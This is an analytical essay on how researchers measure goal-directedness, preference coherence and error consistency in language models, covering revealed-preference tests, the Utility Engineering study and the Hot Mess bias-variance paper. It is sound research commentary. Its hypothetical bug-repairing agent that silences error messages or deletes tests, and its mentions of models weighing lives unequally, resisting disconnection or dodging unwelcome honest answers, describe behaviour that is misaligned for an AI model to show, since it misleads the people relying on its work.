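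Carlsmith gives the example of two equally intelligent and fit applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob cares about animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities. Fred loves the work. Bob will probably do the job worse even though he tries his best, because he handles the animals gently and his distress distracts him. His compassion is part of his values and also limits what he can do. He would be just as gentle in a separate test of moving animals, so Everitt and colleagues' ratio would probably give him a high score and count his compassion as a lack of ability.

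The useless key may be a similar case. If the model has learned a habit of moving towards keys, there may be no fact about whether that habit is a belief that keys are useful, a desire for keys or a flaw in planning. An experimenter could still tell the model that the key does nothing. If the model then ignored the key, the habit would at least respond to information as a belief does.

Carlsmith gives much of the best reply to the worry about messiness. People can work towards almost any goal described to them, so they must have some reasoning ability they can redirect, and AI systems that handle equally varied tasks will need one too. Carlsmith also expects habits to persist, because they are faster and often better in familiar conditions. A bond trader's instincts may beat explicit calculation in the bond market but fail in other markets.

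Some direct evidence now shows that researchers can move a model's goal separately from the skill that serves it. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave the coding model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct lists of two to four small programming tasks, such as checking whether a list contains a palindrome. They looked for attention heads (components that bring information from earlier text to the current token) that carry the next task. They could get a correct description of that task from the output of 122 heads more than 90% of the time, three tokens before the model began to write the code for it. When they copied this output into a run in a different programming language, the model carried out the same task in the new language about 87% of the time. The copied output specified the task, and the model used its own knowledge of the new language to carry it out.

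That is close to Carlsmith's slot and engine, but on a small scale. The goals were short steps listed in the prompt, and Sen Sharma and colleagues add that models of this size don't robustly keep to a goal when they meet unexpected obstacles. The result gives little evidence about goals that a model acquires in training, which seem more likely to be tangled up with its capabilities.

### Whether an objective measurement is possible

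In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a measurement of goal-directedness describes how well an observer's model fits a system, rather than a property inside the system. One reason is that the same behaviour can fit goals described at different levels of detail. A tennis player's behaviour, for example, may fit both the goal of winning a match and the goal of winning it within a certain time. In the grid with two equally short routes, an observer who takes the goal to be "reach the exit" will regard the choice of route as irrelevant, while one who takes it to be "reach the exit with a key" will count that choice as part of pursuing the goal.

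They argue that looking inside a system doesn't settle the matter, because different systems can implement the same goal in different ways and part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse can be searching for cheese while representing only something yellow. To support this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained probes to identify a network's task from its weights. The probes did no better than chance.

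The experiment is weaker than the argument because it used the raw weights of many separate networks, whereas Arghal and colleagues probed the activity of a single model as it ran. Goals can take many internal forms, which is a serious problem for a probe meant to work on every system, but much less so for one that researchers train and test on the same model. It becomes a problem again when researchers compare two versions of a model, because a probe built for the early version may not work on the later one. If each version has its own probe, a difference in the results may come from the probes rather than the models.

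Sen Sharma and colleagues offer a stronger answer, because they changed the model's goal signal and its behaviour changed with it. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* likewise proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those that store information about them. But the coding study also supports part of Rajcic and Søgaard's case. The model seems to keep returning to the task description in the prompt, comparing it with the code written so far and working out what remains, rather than forming a goal once and holding on to it. When the researchers changed what a wider set of 250 heads read from the description, the model switched to the substituted task about 94% of the time. The goal was therefore partly in the text outside the model. Redundancy also made the goal hard to locate inside the model. Performance stayed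 largely intact when the researchers cut the original 122 heads off from the task, and fell sharply only when they cut off all 250.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. That may be enough for comparing two versions of a system, since observers who agree on a method and on how to describe the goal can assess both versions in the same way. The comparison becomes misleading if the description fits one version better than the other, as it might if a later version of the grid agent stopped collecting useless keys.

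## Consistent choice as a measure of rationality

Economists can score rationality without knowing the chooser's goal. They record a person's choices and check whether any single ranking of outcomes would explain all of them. This measures coherence of preference, one of the four aspects of quality.

Suppose a shopper spends all her money on apples and pears. On Monday apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and on Tuesday the prices swap.

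| Day | Prices (apple, pear) | Bought (apples, pears) | Cost | Rejected | What it would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | (4, 2) | 8 |
| Tuesday | (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | (2, 4) | 8 |

On Monday she chose (2, 4) when she could have afforded the (4, 2) bundle with money to spare, so economists infer that she prefers (2, 4). A preference inferred from choices is called a *revealed preference*. Her choice on Tuesday reveals the opposite preference, so no single ranking of the bundles fits both days.

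The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out contradictions like this, including those that run through a chain of purchases. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices satisfy GARP exactly when we can explain them all with a utility function that is continuous, concave and increasing in the amount of each good.

Few people satisfy the axiom perfectly, so Afriat also proposed an index of how close they come. It is the largest number e between 0 and 1 for which some well-behaved utility function U gives

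U(xᵢ) ≥ U(x) for every bundle x with pᵢ · x ≤ e · pᵢ · xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the bundle bought at prices pᵢ. In effect, the economist shrinks every budget by the same fraction until the contradictions disappear. If e is 0.9, the shopper's budget is 9 and she could still have afforded the rejected bundle each day, so the contradiction remains. At 0.8 the rejected bundle costs exactly her budget of 8, and she could be indifferent between the two. Her index is therefore 0.8. Roughly speaking, she wasted a fifth of her money.

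The index doesn't depend on whether the shopper prefers apples or pears, but it does depend on the economist's assumption that only the number of each matters to her. If she prefers pears on Mondays and apples on Tuesdays, her choices can look inconsistent under that assumption even though she hasn't contradicted herself.

A perfect score also doesn't show that a shopper was trying to achieve anything. Someone who, without thinking, always spends half her money on apples and half on pears scores 1, because this habit happens to maximise the number of apples multiplied by the number of pears.

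### People and an early language model

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues measured the quality of people's decisions by how consistent they were with utility maximisation. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided tokens between a blue account and a red one, at an exchange rate that a computer picked at random. The blog post *Who is rational?* (2011) gives the sample as 1,182 households in the Netherlands.

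Scores varied widely. Choi and colleagues found higher consistency among men, younger people, and people with more income or education. People whose scores were one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth, after allowing for current income, education and family structure. The result changed little when Choi and colleagues also allowed for past income, risk tolerance and the results of a personality test.

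The index's link with wealth suggests that it measures something that matters outside the laboratory. It is also linked with education, which suggests that it partly measures ability, since comparing bundles at unfamiliar prices takes some skill with numbers. A person who is bad at arithmetic will make inconsistent choices even if her preferences are settled.

The same problem appears in the first test of this kind on a language model. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, sets of 25 decisions about how to divide 100 points between two goods. Each set used a different pair of goods: two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for oneself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The model went through each set 100 times, and 347 people took part in a parallel experiment. The table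 gives average values of Afriat's index.

| Type of choice | People, standard version | GPT, standard version | GPT, prices inverted | GPT, 11 fixed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the standard version, GPT scored higher than the human participants in all four domains, and higher than the average of 0.918 that Chen and colleagues calculated from earlier studies of people. The test was hard enough that 99.9% of simulated subjects who chose at random violated GARP.

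But the advantage depended on how prices were presented. The standard version gave them as "1 point = X units", and the inverted version as "Y points = 1 unit". The same bundles were affordable in both, yet GPT's choices were much less consistent in the inverted version, and, except for food, GPT barely cut its purchases of a good when the price rose. People also became less consistent, but by less. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may have fallen back on common phrases such as "50-50 split" in an unfamiliar task, but they leave the cause open.

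The model probably handled one form of the arithmetic better than the other, since inverting a price is unlikely to have changed its preference for tomatoes. If a later version learned to handle both forms, its index would rise with no change in its preferences or in how it pursued them.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Most of the things an AI system might care about have no price, so in *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between outcomes, each described in a sentence, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". To estimate the probability that a model would choose one outcome over the other, they generally ran each prompt ten times and swapped the order of the options.

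With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about. Mazeika and colleagues started with a random selection of pairs, then repeatedly added pairs whose outcomes seemed close in value and had appeared in few comparisons.

To turn the answers into utilities, they used a Thurstonian model, in which the value of an outcome varies from one question to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

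P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the fitted averages for a horse, a kayak and $10 are 2, 1 and 0, and each variance is 0.5. The language model should choose the horse over the kayak 84% of the time, the kayak over the $10 84% of the time, and the horse over the $10 98% of the time. If it usually takes the $10 instead of the horse, its choices don't fit the ranking.

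Mazeika and colleagues scored coherence by how decisive a model was, how often its preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle (horse over kayak, kayak over $10, $10 over horse), and how well utilities fitted to some of its choices predicted others. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, while the largest models produced them in less than 1%.

All three scores were higher for models that did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. More capable models also assigned a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100, a utility closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes. When they answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models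 "in a meaningful sense".

The correlation has since held up under a stricter method. *AI Revealed Preferences* tested 20 models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4. Each model chose between two questions or two pieces of professional work, and then had to start on its choice. The more capable models again had fewer cycles and stronger preferences.

### Better pursuit or better reading

Suppose a small model always prefers lower inflation but sometimes misreads "The Federal Reserve raises interest rates by 2% to combat inflation" as bad news. Its choices will form cycles even though its preference is stable. The variance σ² in the Thurstonian model does not separate misreading from indecision, much as MEG's rationality parameter did not separate a mouse with a poor nose from a half-hearted one. A later version that reads better will have a smaller variance, fewer cycles and more predictable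 choices.

Better reading probably explains a large part of the correlation. MMLU requires a model to read a question and pick a lettered answer, so some of the same skills raise both scores. Valuing a lottery also takes arithmetic. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of more capable models became more alike, which they attribute to overlapping training data. The utilities would naturally converge if the models were getting better at a shared task, such as judging how good people generally consider an outcome to be.

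They offer some evidence that there is more to it. Small linear probes could predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, and did so more accurately in larger models. They also had models rank the stages of short processes, such as working hard and getting promoted. The larger models' rankings were consistent with valuing earlier stages for what those stages led to. This fit wasn't automatic, because it was much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely. But a model that knows how much people value promotions, and how people get promoted, could produce the same rankings without wanting anything.

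As a control, an experimenter could give the same models the same outcomes in the same format but ask a factual question, such as which event would affect more people. If the weaker models' factual answers formed cycles as often as their preferences did, their incoherence would probably come from errors in reading and judgement. If only their preferences formed cycles, the weaker models would seem to lack a settled preference ranking.

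The cycle score is also less useful for the strongest models, because once cycles are below 1%, there is almost no room to show that the next version is more coherent.

### Changed order and changed wording

A model's answer can also depend on which option comes first. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, offered $3,000 or a car, picked "A" in both orders. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it took the car. They conclude that the model picks "A" in both orders when it is indifferent but has to choose. Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, which made the fitted utilities predict choices considerably better.

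Mazeika and colleagues added this explanation to their paper after critics pointed out that order affected the answer more than content did in several cases. The explanation is plausible for close calls, but order can also distort what a study finds. Oh and Demberg, in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that biases in how options were presented had confounded earlier results on moral choices. Averaging removes the bias from the ranking but also hides how many of a model's answers depended on position.

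Order effects vary among newer models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that listing an option first made it only about 2 percentage points more likely to be chosen on an initial question, and that 82.7% of model-question pairs gave the same answer in all 33 repetitions. GPT-5-mini was an exception, shifting by up to 23 points towards the last-listed option in yes-or-no questions. *AI Revealed Preferences* also found large position biases in several models and corrected for them.

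Wording affects the apparent strength of a model's preferences more than their order. Mazeika and colleagues' most widely discussed result was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A reader who reran part of the experiment with the released code got a ratio of about six to one. When he changed the question to state that the people in the rejected option would die, the ratio fell to 1.7 to one. The ratio of Christian to atheist lives fell from 5.9 to 1.4, but the order of the groups stayed the same.

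In reply, the study's first author said that the two wordings describe different states of the world, so the utilities needn't match. He also agreed that the models have no single utility function, and said that letting them reason before answering brought the ratios much closer to one to one. By contrast, GPT-4o's ranking of outcomes barely changed when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or relabelled the options. The ranking therefore seems fairly robust to superficial changes, but the utilities depend on how the model interprets the question and how long it reasons.

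Context can change what a model chooses. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) offered models a premium product under varied circumstances. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose it when the cues suggested pleasure as when they suggested practical use. Calling the purchase a special treat had the largest effect, an increase of 248% over the matching practical cue. Paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised the rate by 36%. Wanting something nicer as a treat isn't irrational, so the treat result may only show that the options were different. The gift card effect is harder to defend as rational, though people show it too.

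*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) had models compare jokes and choose whom to sacrifice in moral dilemmas under varied prompts, some of which told the model to act as a professional comedian. Several hidden rankings predicted the choices better than one did. Such a model might follow one ranking at a time quite faithfully and still look incoherent to an observer who fits a single utility function to all its choices.

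### From coherent choices to goal-directed agents

Coherence has received special attention in AI alignment because of a family of *coherence arguments*. For example, suppose an agent prefers fast code to readable code, readable to short, and short to fast. It has a short program and pays a penny to swap it for a readable one, another penny to swap that for a fast one, and a third to get the short one back. It now has the program it started with and three fewer pennies.

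The general claim is that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility (the average utility of the possible results, weighted by probability) follows a *dominated strategy*, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and, in at least one situation, certainly does better. On this argument, advanced AI systems will avoid such losses, so they will come to maximise expected utility and therefore pursue goals.

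Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) objected to the last step because every behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches maximises the function that gives 1 to the exact sequence of twitches it produces and 0 to everything else. Armstrong and Mindermann's example of a mouse that wants whatever it did uses the same construction. But a twitching robot isn't goal-directed in any ordinary sense, so maximising a utility function can't be enough to make a system goal-directed.

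Even an agent that loses money through a cycle of trades isn't necessarily incoherent. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, points out that an airline could claim to have exploited a customer who paid to end up where she started, but the customer wanted the trip. If an agent can care about whole histories, and not just about where it ends up, anything it does might be what it wants.

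*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace replies that coherence arguments still describe a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. An agent that cares about its code and keeps losing pennies is failing by its own standards, so it has a reason to fix its preferences. This reply seems right for agents that already have ordinary goals, but it gives no reason to expect the twitching robot to acquire any.

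Another reply is to count only simple utility functions, which would exclude one that lists every twitch. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result weakens this reply, because a short program that produces the twitching can be converted into an almost equally short utility function that rewards it.

Critics have also attacked the step from avoiding losses to maximising utility. *There are no coherence theorems*, an Alignment Forum post by Dan H and Elliott Thornley, argues that an agent can have no preference between some options and still avoid sure losses. For example, an agent might be unable to rank a holiday against a job offer, or against the same offer with a slightly higher salary. It could lose out by swapping the better offer for the holiday, then the holiday for the worse offer. But it can prevent this by never accepting something worse than an option it has already given up, which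 doesn't require a complete ranking.

Shah's objection is weaker against the experiments. Afriat's index and the pairwise tests limit what the utility function may depend on, so a chooser can fail them. For example, Mazeika and colleagues average over the order of the options, which rules out a utility function that rewards choosing "A". A high score is therefore evidence about a model's choices, but it is evidence about the model's goals only if the ranking inferred from those choices guides what the model does.

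### Whether stated preferences guide action

The most direct test is Zhou and Ackerman's experiment with rewards. They first had seven models choose between outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of various nationalities or adopting various policies. For each model and subject, a single ranking based on some of the choices predicted the rest with 94.4% accuracy on average, and at least 88.9% in every case. By the standards of *Utility Engineering*, these were coherent preferences.

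Zhou and Ackerman then told each model that if its essay, abstract, report or translation won a competition, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Each of the 8,400 pairs of texts contained one written for an outcome in the top third of that model's own ranking and one written for an outcome in the bottom third. Judges preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. Plain urging had improved the same kinds of work, so the models were able to write better and the judges were able to detect the improvement.

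One possible explanation is that the models didn't believe the sponsor existed, or thought their effort would make little difference. A person might also write equally well for a charity they love and one they tolerate. But if a ranking doesn't affect effort even when success would bring about the preferred outcome, it barely functions as a goal.

Preferences measured by questionnaires also fail to carry over to games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to standard one-off choices with their play in strategic games. Every model gave high weight to environmental outcomes in the one-off choices, but that weight and the weight on the partner's payoff were substantially lower in the games. Earlier experiments had validated the correlation between such questionnaires and strategic behaviour only in humans.

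*Value Leakage* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It gave models an agentic task that led to a donation, counted their attempts to send it, and found that how long they persisted depended on who would receive the money. Gemini 3.1 Pro was still going after 300 turns in 106 of 850 runs, mostly in the conditions where it was most persistent, and these runs were stopped to limit costs. Perhaps trying again is easier for a model than writing a better essay, or perhaps training had made models sensitive to differences between the recipients.

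The models in *AI Revealed Preferences* also did the tasks they picked. They strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear, and they were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when the work was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative. These preferences predict which task a model will take up when it has a choice. They give little evidence of how fully it will pursue a task once it has started, and the researchers cut off the professional work after 300 tokens.

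Adding costs is a natural way to test how much a preference matters, but the results can be ambiguous. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) describes a simulated environment in which models chose letters to read, some with coins attached, so that researchers could compare the models' choices with their stated preferences. The study acknowledges that some models may simply have been choosing between more and fewer coins, without weighing the coins against the content of the letters.

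On this evidence, a model's stated choices predict its other stated choices very well. They sometimes predict which tasks it takes up and how long it persists, but they hardly predict the quality of its work. For example, a bug-repairing agent might rank working code above broken code every time someone asks, and a later version might do so in every language and format, but neither result would show that the agent is more likely to test its repairs.

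## Whether errors are systematic or random

A model's mistakes may be better evidence of its goals than its stated preferences are. Suppose the bug-repairing agent fails to fix the same bug thirty times. If it silences the error message on every run, that may be its goal. If it deletes a test on one run, reformats the file on the next and then edits the wrong function, no single goal explains its behaviour. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this contrast to ask how AI systems will fail as they become more capable. The systems might steadily pursue a goal nobody intended, or be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. The study, from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, measures one kind of consistency: whether a model makes the same errors when it repeats a task.

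### Thirty answers to one question

When someone estimates the same quantity many times, statisticians divide the error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the average estimate and the truth, and variance is how widely the estimates spread around their own average. With squared distances, the parts add up:

error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues put each multiple-choice question to a model 30 times, using ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and taking three answers with each set. Suppose the correct option is A, and the model picks A 15 times, B 12 times, C 3 times and D never. Each answer becomes a list of four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. The average answer is then (0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0) and the correct one is (1, 0, 0, 0), so the squared bias is

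0.5² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.42.

The variance is the average squared distance between the individual answers and the average answer. That distance is 0.42 for an A, 0.62 for a B and 1.22 for a C, so the variance is

0.5 · 0.42 + 0.4 · 0.62 + 0.1 · 1.22 = 0.58.

*Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Here the score is 0.58 / 1.00 = 0.58. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score near 1 means its answers are scattered around an average that is almost right. The table compares this model with three others.

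| Answers to the question | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| B on every run | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Each option equally often, in the long run | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| A 15 times, B 12 times, C 3 times | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| A 29 times, B once | 0.002 | 0.064 | 0.97 |

A model that guesses at random scores 0.50, while one that makes an error once in thirty runs scores 0.97. The ratio describes what a model's errors are like, and a model with very few errors can still score close to 1.

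Variance also depends on how a model expresses uncertainty. Suppose two models treat answers A and B as equally likely. One picks a letter at random each time, so its squared bias and variance are both 0.5. The other reports a 50% probability for each option on every run, so its variance is zero. Their uncertainty is the same, but variance makes up half of the first model's error and none of the second's. Partly for this reason, Hägele and colleagues asked the leading models for probabilities, and they mostly used a logarithmic version of the bias-variance split. They got similar results when the models chose a letter instead.

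The programming experiments used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks taken from real software projects, and recorded whether the agent's code passed each of a task's unit tests (small checks on one piece of behaviour). If the agent passes a test in a fraction p of its runs, the squared bias is (1 − p)², the variance is p(1 − p) and the total error is 1 − p. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, so for a single test it equals p, the pass rate. An agent that passes in 12 runs out of 30 has an error-incoherence of 0.4, which rises to 0.8 if the agent improves to 24 runs.

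### A better agent with a higher score

The same thing can happen across a whole set of bugs. Suppose an early version of the bug-repairing agent always repairs 40 bugs out of 100, repairs each of another 40 on half of its runs, and never repairs the last 20, for a success rate of 60%. A later version always repairs 80 and repairs each of the other 20 on half of its runs, for a success rate of 90%. With one pass-or-fail test for each bug, the split looks like this.

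| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Later version | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The later version's random error halved, but its error-incoherence doubled because its consistent error fell even faster. Anyone who read the last column as a measure of how reliably the agent pursues repairs would conclude that the agent had got worse.

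Hägele and colleagues chose a ratio because they expect both kinds of error to shrink as models improve, and they wanted to know what the remaining errors look like, regardless of how many there are. That is a reasonable question about future accidents, but the variance itself is more useful for comparing two versions of a system, because a drop in variance shows that the later version behaves more consistently. However, the variance can also rise when an agent improves. If an agent goes from never repairing a particular bug to repairing it on half of its runs, the variance for that bug rises from 0 to 0.25.

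### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, by how many tokens a model spent reasoning about them. Variance accounted for a larger share of the error on questions where the model reasoned longer. This pattern appeared in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, which were among the leading reasoning models in the summer of 2025. It also appeared on SWE-bench, where they counted the agent's actions instead of its tokens. They call this pattern their most robust finding.

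The researchers also tried questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected, and counted the answer its developers would want as correct. Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every run of one such question, though the researchers picked that example because its variance was among the highest. When they removed the options and let models answer freely, they had no correct answer to measure bias against, so they turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured the spread. With a few exceptions, answers that took more reasoning varied more.

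A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026), a LessWrong critique, calls the finding trivially obvious. The commenter argues that harder tasks cause more mistakes and nothing suggests that a wrong goal would matter more on them, so the share of random error has to rise. But the commenter assumes that mistakes from lack of skill are always random. A model that has learned a false fact will give the same wrong answer every time, which counts as bias. In the study's data, both bias and variance were higher on the questions that took more reasoning. The share of random error rose because variance rose faster, but it could have fallen if bias had risen faster instead.

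Accuracy fell as reasoning got longer, so length may still be a proxy for difficulty. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question at the median length. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer runs. Splitting the SWE-bench runs by number of actions gave a similar result.

Errors can become more random while accuracy stays the same. Suppose that in short runs an agent always repairs one bug and never repairs another, while in long runs it repairs each of them half of the time. Its success rate is 50% in both cases, but its error-incoherence is 0 in the short runs and 0.5 in the long ones.

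Another critic on LessWrong accepts the correlation but argues that it may come from the questions rather than the models. A short argument might plausibly support only one or two of the four options, while a long one could be built for any of them, so longer runs would end in more varied answers whichever model was answering. This explanation fits the comparison within questions and the original sorting equally well.

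A run's length might also be a result of the trouble that scattered the answers, rather than the cause of the scatter. A run that gets into difficulty will tend to last longer, because the model detects a problem and tries something else. Hägele and colleagues didn't investigate the mechanism, although they point out that small random departures accumulate over a series of steps unless something corrects them.

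### Larger budgets and averaged answers

Many reasoning models have a setting, called the reasoning budget, that limits or extends how much they reason. When Hägele and colleagues raised this budget on GPQA, the models got more questions right, and error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning alone made errors less consistent, a larger budget should have raised error-incoherence. The drop was much smaller than the difference in error-incoherence between naturally long and short runs. Hägele and colleagues suspect that models with larger budgets are better at backtracking and correcting errors. To check, they counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" while reasoning, but found no clear pattern.

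The study also cites some contrary evidence from Ghosal and colleagues, whose models gave more varied answers when extra "Wait" tokens were inserted to make them keep reasoning. Forcing a model to continue after it would have stopped is different from giving it a larger reasoning budget at the start, so both results may be right.

Averaging several answers is a more reliable way to reduce random error. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as expected from theory, and the bias stayed the same. For the model that picked A 15 times out of 30, averaging ten answers would cut the variance from 0.58 to 0.058 and the error-incoherence from 0.58 to about 0.12.

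This is the study's clearest example of a gain in consistency alone. The underlying model has learned nothing and is equally far from the correct answer on average, but the combined system's answers vary much less between runs. Someone who compared only the two systems' scores might have concluded that the combined system knew more. The method is less practical for an agent, which usually can't take an action thirty times and average the results, because a single run can do irreversible harm, such as deleting a customer's files.

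### Models of different sizes

Hägele and colleagues gave questions from MMLU to Qwen3 models of various sizes to see how the split changes with capability. They grouped the questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate, and bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group. Variance fell quickly on the easy questions but slowly on the hardest ones, so the larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest. The pattern was much the same on GPQA. The errors of Google's Gemma 3 models also became slightly less consistent with size on the hardest MMLU questions, but those of Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

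On the hardest questions, the larger Qwen3 models resemble the later bug-repairing agent. They make fewer errors of both kinds, and the ratio rises because consistent errors decrease faster than random ones. This doesn't suggest that getting bigger made the models worse at sticking to a goal.

Mistakes in the answer key may partly explain the result on easy questions. The calculation assumes that every listed answer is correct. If a question about capital cities lists the wrong city, a knowledgeable model will give the right city every time and the method will record a large bias. As models improve, their real mistakes on easy questions become rare, so faulty answer keys could account for a growing share of the recorded errors and make them look more consistent. The study doesn't estimate the size of this effect.

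Hägele and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment to find out whether a model learns the right target before it learns to pursue that target reliably. They wrote a simple optimiser that moves downhill in small steps of fixed length towards the lowest point of a stretched, four-dimensional bowl,

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

where b is the lowest point and A determines how steep the bowl is in each direction. They then trained transformers (the kind of network behind language models) to predict the optimiser's next step. The smallest had about 47,000 parameters and the largest 5 million. After training, each one took 2,048 steps by itself from each of 4,096 starting points.

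As the transformers got larger, they finished closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. For a one-dimensional example with invented numbers, suppose the lowest point is at 0. A small model finishes three runs at 2, 3 and 4, so its squared bias is 9, its variance is 0.67 and its error-incoherence is 0.07. A large model finishes at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, so its squared bias is 0, its variance is 0.17 and its error-incoherence is 1. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learn the correct objective faster than they learn to sustain long, coherent sequences of actions.

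RobertM objects that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a propensity to do something else. This seems right. Every transformer learned from the same optimiser with the same objective. The small ones were biased because at some point they could no longer follow its path and stalled, which is weak evidence that they were aiming to stop there. The experiment shows that larger models follow the path further, which is a gain in skill, but it can't show that they also acquired a better goal.

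"Variance" also has a different meaning in this experiment. The transformers always took their most probable next step, so each would repeat the same path from the same starting point. The spread in their results must therefore come from the different starting points, and it measures how well a skill carries over from one situation to another. The GPQA variance measures how much a model's 30 answers to the same question differ.

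RobertM adds that such a small experiment provides almost no evidence about superintelligent systems. One of the researchers replied that trends in small systems have often extrapolated well to large ones, and that such measurements should predict the errors of future systems better than thought experiments do. That may be true of overall error, which is well known to decline steadily with size. It is much less clear that the balance between bias and variance extrapolates as well, since the language models in the same study didn't show a single trend.

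### Asking people who is a hot mess

The idea that smarter systems might be less coherent came from a 2023 survey by Sohl-Dickstein, who is also one of the study's authors. He asked one person to list well-known machine learning models, another non-human organisms, a third famous people and a fourth institutions, which gave him 60 entities. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence, so no rater could fit one ranking to the other. All of them had or were working towards a PhD, and he didn't tell them his hypothesis.

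The instructions were meant to separate an entity's ability from its use of that ability. Raters of intelligence were told to consider capability and ignore, as far as they could, how effectively the entity used it. Raters of coherence judged how well a single fixed utility function would explain the entity's behaviour, how well that behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

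Within each category (living creatures, organisations and machine learning models), the entities ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. The raters also judged the machine learning models to be far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution may explain the difference, because extra intelligence only persists in a species if the animals use it.

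The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein says this should make people suspicious of what the coherence question measured. He also suggests that smarter entities may only seem less coherent. People may understand fewer of a crow's actions than a sea anemone's, and an action looks purposeless when they can't see its purpose. He describes the survey as a pilot with suggestive results.

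The coherence question also combines different properties, as a commenter on RobertM's post argues. A thermostat has one simple goal and Google has thousands of complicated ones, so a utility function describes the thermostat better. That doesn't mean Google's departments undermine one another. Someone who keeps making and abandoning the same resolution is incoherent in the self-undermining sense, even if they have only one goal. If more capable entities merely tend to have more goals, the survey's result is unsurprising and implies little about how well they pursue each one.

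An incoherent entity can still do harm. People harm less intelligent animals all the time, however incoherent people are. The discussion *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* includes a sceptical reconstruction of Sohl-Dickstein's argument that seems to imply more powerful agents can't harm weaker ones. But his rough product of capability and coherence allows for such harm, because high capability can offset low coherence.

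### Whether larger models are more incoherent

The paper's abstract states that in several settings larger, more capable models are more incoherent than smaller ones. RobertM accepts this as technically true but calls the emphasis selective, because consistency stayed the same or improved with size in most experiments. For example, Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five question groups and rose only on the hardest.

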